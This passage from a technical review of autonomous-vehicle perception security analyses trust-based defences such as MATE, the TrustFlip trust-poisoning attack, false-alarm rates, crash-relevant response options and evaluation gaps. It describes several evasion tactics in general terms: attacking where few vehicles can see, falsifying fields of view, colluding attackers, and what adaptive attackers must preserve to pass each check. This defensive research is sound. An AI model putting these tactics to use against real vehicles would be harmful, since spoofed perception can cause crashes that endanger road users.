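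MATE represents trust by a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each value between 0 and 1 is. Beta(1, 1) treats all values as equally likely. The mean of Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the distribution generally narrows as evidence increases the two numbers. The update is simple addition:

$$\alpha' = \alpha+\sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad \beta' = \beta+\sum_i w_i(1-v_i).$$

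Suppose a new track starts at Beta(1, 1). One participant with a trust of 0.5 reports it, and three participants with a trust of 0.8 should see it but don't. If the rule weights each participant by its trust, $\alpha$ becomes $1+0.5=1.5$ and $\beta$ becomes $1+3\times0.8=3.4$, so the track's mean trust is $1.5/4.9\approx0.31$. Another version of the rule gives disagreement extra weight. If each denial counted double, the mean would be 0.21.

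MATE also uses the trust in tracks to update the trust in participants. Trust in a participant falls when it reports a track with low trust or fails to report one with high trust. If the participant in the example also started at Beta(1, 1), and MATE used the track's mean of 0.31 as evidence with full weight, the participant's distribution would become Beta(1.31, 1.69), with a mean of 0.44, and its next report would count for less.

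Finally, MATE uses trust to weight the fusion. In a Kalman filter, the gain sets how far each detection moves a track. MATE reduces the gain for participants with low trust. Hallyburton and Pajic intended this as a defence against translation. If an honest participant and an attacker both have a trust of 0.8, and the attacker reports the van half a metre off, a simple weighted average puts the van 25 centimetres from its true position. If the attacker's trust falls to 0.2, the error falls to 10 centimetres.

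Hallyburton and Pajic report that MATE significantly reduced fusion error in tests with attackers and accurately detected the compromised participants. The three main case studies cover false positives and a removal. The threat model and attack settings include translation, but Hallyburton and Pajic give no separate result for it in the main text or appendix.

Whether MATE detects a moved object probably depends heavily on the size of the shift. If an attacker reports the van at 35 metres instead of 20, MATE should collect two pieces of evidence against the attacker, one for reporting a van that nobody else detects and one for failing to report the real van. A shift of half a metre still matches the honest tracks, so it counts as agreement. Zhang and colleagues found that MATE detected at most 5% of PosePert attacks, no more than the 5% false-alarm rate. The attacker's trust stayed stable,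 so there was no basis for reducing the gain.

### Thin coverage, collusion and hidden views

The same arithmetic shows when trust estimates become unreliable. In the table, each report or denial is weighted by the participant's trust, which is 0.5 for an attacker acting alone and 0.8 for everyone else, including the three colluding attackers.

| Reports about one new track | Trust in the track | Mean |
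|---|---|---|
| One attacker reports a false car, three honest participants deny it | Beta(1.5, 3.4) | 0.31 |
| One attacker reports a false car, one honest participant denies it | Beta(1.5, 1.8) | 0.45 |
| One attacker reports a false car where nobody else can see | Beta(1.5, 1) | 0.60 |
| Three colluding attackers report a false car, one honest participant denies it | Beta(3.4, 1.8) | 0.65 |
| All four participants report a real car, the attacker half a metre off | Beta(3.9, 1) | 0.80 |

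MATE has little or no evidence against a false track in places that few other vehicles can observe. An attacker who waits for such places before attacking keeps a good reputation, though objects that no other vehicle can see tend to be further from the victim and less likely to affect its driving.

Colluding attackers can outvote honest participants, and this problem isn't limited to MATE. *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that several attackers can form a "pseudo-consensus" that misleads any defence based on a single measure of agreement. Its defence combines three measures: agreement across the whole feature grid, agreement within smaller regions, and how well the features fit the layout that the car's own sensors detect. With four attackers in simulation, the detector kept an average precision of 0.69, while defences that used one measure did much worse. However, the attackers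 worked independently, so the test doesn't show how GLST handles coordinated attacks. The test also counted any box with an IoU of at least 0.3 as correct, so a car 1.8 metres wide could be almost a metre out of place sideways and still count as correctly detected.

A participant can also falsify its field of view. To hide the van, an attacker can claim that something blocks its view, and MATE then doesn't penalize it for not reporting the van. Other participants with a clear view can still keep the van in the shared list, so this works best when attackers collude or few other participants can see the van.

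Keeping a longer record of each participant's behavior could make it harder for attackers to regain a good reputation. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) presents STTrust, which combines consistency over time with each participant's history. STTrust improved detection of attacks designed to resemble honest data, including those prepared without access to the victim's model.

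Most of these defences assume that the receiving car can trust its own data. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) drops this assumption and considers attackers who may control any of the vehicles, including the one fusing the data, as long as at least one is uncompromised. This threat model fits the LiDAR attacks described earlier, because malicious code in a car's own sensor would make CAD and PoseGuard rely on false data.

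### Making an honest car look dishonest

Two honest vehicles can disagree about an object because they view it from different angles. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TrustFlip, an attack that exploits this without sending false messages or compromising any vehicle. The attacker places on the road an object shaped so that LiDAR detectors miss it from directly behind but detect it from the side. The car behind it honestly reports no object, and the defence treats that car as at fault for the disagreement.

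In simulated traffic with one common detector, MATE wrongly distrusted the targeted car in 87.76% of cases, compared with 12.93% when an ordinary car replaced the special object. With scenes reconstructed from real recordings, the figures were 55% and 28%, so normal sensor errors already reduced trust in honest cars considerably. The effect on detection was moderate. Average precision fell by up to 6 percentage points across the full simulated benchmark, while removing the targeted car's data completely would have lowered it by 5 to 11 points.

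Liu and colleagues also built full-size prototypes of two of the objects. With all vehicles stationary, a LiDAR-based detector missed them from behind and detected them from the side, as intended. These tests didn't include connected vehicles or a trust system.

The proposed remedy, TrustReflect, has each vehicle first run the defence on its own data and mark any suspicious region as uncertain. The other vehicles then leave that region out of the trust calculation. This reduced MATE's error rate in the simulated case from 88% to about 29%. But a dishonest vehicle could avoid a penalty for hiding an object by marking the region around it as uncertain, much as it could by falsifying its field of view.

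Liu and colleagues found that defences sensitive to a disagreement about one object were generally easier to trick into excluding an honest car. ROBOSAC, which compares whole sets of detected boxes, rarely excluded the targeted car because one missing object hardly changes the set. It detected at most 5% of the PosePert attacks for much the same reason. PoseGuard compares features around single objects, so it could be vulnerable to objects like those in TrustFlip, but neither study tested this.

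## False alarms, responses and attackers who know the check

TrustFlip provokes false alarms about an honest car, but a check can raise too many without any attacker. A car that tracks 10 objects and checks each one 10 times a second makes 360,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of the checks on genuine objects raise an alarm, the car has 360 false alarms an hour, or one every 10 seconds. Few published checks have a false-alarm rate close to 0.1%. ADoPT, for example, flagged 4.5% of unattacked frames at its better setting, which would be 1,620 an hour at 10 frames a second.

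### How many alarms to wait for

The car could wait for several alarms in a row about the same object before responding. If errors in successive frames are independent, two false alarms in a row happen about once every 2.8 hours, and three in a row about once every 2,800 hours. Even the three-alarm rate may be too high, because attacks are rare. If a car met one attack every 10,000 hours and always caught it, it would still have three or four false alarms for every real one.

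The calculation fails when errors persist. A camera system that misjudges the size of an unusual trailer will probably misjudge it again a tenth of a second later. Suppose 0.1% of checks still start a false alarm, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of recurring in the next frame. This produces about 36 runs of false alarms an hour, lasting 10 frames on average, and about 29 of them last at least three frames. To act on less than one false alarm an hour, the car would have to wait for 36 alarms in a row before responding.

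Waiting also delays the response to a real attack, especially if the check misses some of the attacked frames. The table counts each unbroken run of false alarms once. Its last column assumes that the check catches the attack in half of the frames, at random.

| Alarms required in a row | False alarms an hour, independent errors | False alarms an hour, persistent errors | Average delay added |
|---|---|---|---|
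| 1 | 360 | 36 | None |
| 2 | 0.36 | 32 | 0.4 s |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 29 | 1.2 s |

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculate a car's stopping distance in metres as

$$d=\frac{s\,r}{3.6}+\frac{s^2}{250f},$$

where $s$ is the speed in km/h, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction of the road. They cite average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for self-driving cars from Google and Mercedes-Benz. With 0.9 seconds, a car travelling at 90 km/h needs about 66 metres on dry asphalt ($f=0.75$) and 152 metres on a wet road with $f=0.25$. A delay of 1.2 seconds adds 30 metres to both.

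Detectors can follow false data much sooner than that. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues tested a version of CenterPoint that combines four frames. One attacked frame hid the target about 47% of the time, even though the other three were genuine. After four attacked frames, the rate was about 90%. Raising the confidence threshold wouldn't solve the problem for added objects, because most detectors scored at least a fifth of the phantoms they detected above 0.7.

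A better way to reduce false alarms is to check fewer objects. Zhang, Luo and colleagues suggest concentrating defences on high-risk situations. If only two of the ten objects could affect the car's path, checking just those two would cut the original 360 false alarms to 72 with no added delay.

### What the car should do after an alarm

The right response depends on what the attacker did, which is usually unknown to the car. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) also treats the attack as unknown and looks for the traces that different attacks leave in raw LiDAR data. For instance, one way of hiding an obstacle leaves artificial points between the obstacle and the sensor. The paper considers attacks that add or hide obstacles, but not attacks that move them.

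| Response | Object added | Object removed from one sensor's data | Object moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the disputed object | Removes the phantom | Discards the remaining correct detection | Removes the false position but may leave nothing at the true one |
| Keep every reported position | Car may brake for the phantom | Keeps the real object | Car can plan for the nearer position |
| Slow down | Costs time and may surprise traffic behind | Gives more time to stop | Gives more time to stop |
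| Hand over control | Driver can see that the road is empty | Driver can see the object | Driver can see the true position |

Dropping the object is the most dangerous response to a translation. If an attacker shifts the van from 20 metres to 35, cascaded fusion outputs only the false box. If a check correctly deletes this box, the planner's list contains no van, and the car may accelerate towards the real one.

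A false alarm that removes a real vehicle from the detections for half a second could cause a crash. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) reports simulations that altered the detections received by an emergency braking system and an adaptive cruise control. When the vehicle ahead disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds on a motorway, the car crashed in 27.3% of runs. The crash often happened after the vehicle ahead had reappeared, because the controller treated that vehicle as a new object and braked late.

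Keeping both positions is safer if the attacker has made the van appear farther away. The planner can brake for the van at 20 metres and ignore the false position at 35. If the attacker has made the van appear at 8 metres instead of 20, the car brakes unnecessarily but still has the van's real position. A system that takes distance only from LiDAR would first need another distance estimate, perhaps from the van's height in the image. The drawback is that phantoms would also stay in the list.

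The car can slow down without knowing which position is true. By the formula above, reducing speed from 90 to 72 km/h shortens the stopping distance on dry asphalt by 20 metres, more than the 15-metre error in the van's position. However, this reduction takes 2.5 seconds at a gentle deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. An attacker who only wants to disrupt traffic could also trigger the alarm on purpose.

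Ganiuly and colleagues tested three similar safeguards: waiting for an obstacle to persist before emergency braking, limiting sudden changes in braking, and slowing down when detections become unstable. They report fewer collisions and fewer false emergency stops. Waiting should help against brief phantoms, since 72.6% of the phantoms that caused emergency braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Waiting would help less against the phantoms in *ATLAS*, which last 3.2 seconds.

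A smooth translation might not trigger any of these safeguards, because the car detects the object steadily. When Ganiuly and colleagues made obstacles on a motorway appear 20% further away, the car braked half a second later on average. In 18.7% of runs, it came within 1 second of a collision at its current speed. The exact rates need some caution, because the braking system's threshold was 1.2 seconds, yet it braked in 6.1% of normal runs, where the reported time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds.

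Handing over control works only if someone is ready to drive. Vassilev and colleagues give typical human reaction times of 0.5 to 2 seconds, but report that they can reach 8 seconds when an automated system disengages. In 8 seconds, a car at 90 km/h travels 200 metres. A robotaxi without a driver needs a response it can carry out itself.

### What an adaptive attacker has to preserve

Most of the detection rates in earlier sections apply to attackers who did not try to evade the check. An adaptive attacker designs the false data to pass it. Hallyburton and Pajic cite Carlini and Wagner, who bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs to neural networks. Checks on vehicle data may be harder to bypass because the attacker has to satisfy physical constraints as well as get past a neural network, but attackers still have some way to bypass each family of checks.

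- Physics: the point cloud has to be physically possible with the object at its false distance. This usually requires control of most of the points, which code inside the sensor has and a roadside laser may not.
- Motion over time: the false position must change no faster than a real vehicle could move. The attacker needs no second sensor, but has to follow the target and sustain the attack over many frames.
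- Several sensors: a small displacement can stay within the other sensor's normal error. A larger one requires the attacker to falsify both sensors so that their distances agree.
- Several models reading one image: the models have to make the same mistake. The attacker needs access to all of them, or an attack that also works on models it wasn't designed for.
- Relations between objects: the moved object has to keep its place in the order of nearby objects. The attacker needs to know where those objects are, or has to falsify the camera's description of the scene too.
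- Shared vehicle data: the false data must agree with what honest vehicles can observe. The attacker needs to know their fields of view or control several participants.

Khan and colleagues estimate that attacking a camera and a LiDAR together would require aligning the two signals to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds and knowing roughly how the sensors are positioned relative to each other. They simulated the result of such an attack by inserting a pedestrian into a KITTI image and adding matching LiDAR points. In their published example, the detector scored the false pedestrian 0.74 and a real car 0.43. They call the detector a fusion model, but it was PointPillars, which in its standard form uses only LiDAR, so the false image may not have affected the result.

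Some researchers, including CARLO's designers, have attacked their own checks, mostly measuring how often an attack succeeded. For translation attacks, it would be more useful to fix the false-alarm rate and measure the largest displacement that still passes the check. Hallyburton and Pajic's optimisation does this with image overlap as the constraint, but they didn't repeat it with their scene-graph check added.

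### Gaps in published evaluations

The two systematisations, published in September 2025 and April 2026, show that most research is far from running such tests. Zhang, Luo and colleagues warn that adaptive attackers can undermine hardware defences, sensor fusion and more robust models. But they leave stealthiness out of their systematic analysis and don't count how many defences researchers tested against adaptive attacks.

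Both reviews found little testing of sensor fusion. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found it in 4 of 59 attacks. Khan and colleagues found 7 studies of attacks on fusion among their 48, and cited only 4 that attacked several sensors at once.

Researchers nevertheless often recommend fusion as a defence. According to Khan and colleagues, papers that demonstrate an attack on one sensor commonly suggest adding other sensors without testing whether the fusion software would stop the attack. They count 16 papers with defences meant for multi-sensor systems, and argue that the field wrongly assumes redundancy is secure by itself. Zhang, Luo and colleagues do cite benchmarks in which fusion improved robustness to single-sensor attacks. But the benefit depends on the fusion design and the attack, so each combination needs its own test.

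Tests on real vehicles and complete driving systems are also scarce. Khan and colleagues found real-world tests in only 15 of the 48 studies, and even fewer in varied weather and light. They found no studies of gradual performance loss, such as when malware slowly corrupts a LiDAR's calibration. Zhang, Luo and colleagues criticise researchers for connecting a few models and treating the result as a complete driving system. Their own demonstrations also chained separate detection, tracking and prediction models, and they acknowledge that real-world tests are still needed.

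Khan and colleagues attribute these gaps partly to cost. Real tests require closed tracks, safety drivers and instrumented cars, while common simulators don't model laser pulses or camera saturation well enough to replace them. Few research groups combine expertise in signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering.

*ATLAS*, published two months after the second review, provides a common benchmark for part of the problem. It applies 12 versions of its attacks to 195 recorded drives, producing more than 460,000 point clouds, and its code lets other researchers generate the same data. The attacks are simulated and only add or remove objects. They also don't adapt to a particular check, so a defence that does well on them could still fail against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

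The table summarises the evidence for each family of checks. "Tested" means researchers tried an attack with that outcome, whether or not the check caught it. "Argued" means the conclusion rests on reasoning, and "unknown" means none of the studies discussed here settles the question.

| Family of checks | Object added | Object removed | Object moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR physics | Tested: works best at close range | Tested: shadows can reveal hidden objects | Tested: older checks mostly failed |
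| LiDAR motion over time | Tested: attacks lasting one frame | Unknown | Argued: a slow shift can pass |
| Sensors compared in the image | Tested: partial protection | Tested: camera often keeps the object | Tested: often failed |
| Sensors compared by 3D tracks | Tested: stopped nearly all false tracks | Tested: lost more real objects | Tested: stopped false tracks but lost real objects |
| Two models reading one image | Unknown for a single object | Unknown for a single object | Argued: misses a change in distance |
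| Relations within one image | Tested: detected many | Tested: weak in busy scenes | Argued: unsuitable |
| Scene graphs from two sensors | Argued: adds little to comparing object lists | Argued: adds little to comparing object lists | Tested: three cases, no error rates |
| Maps and features shared between vehicles | Tested: caught most | Tested: caught most | Tested: missed many small shifts |
| Trust in other vehicles | Tested: works with enough honest observers | Tested: works with enough honest observers | Tested: missed small shifts |
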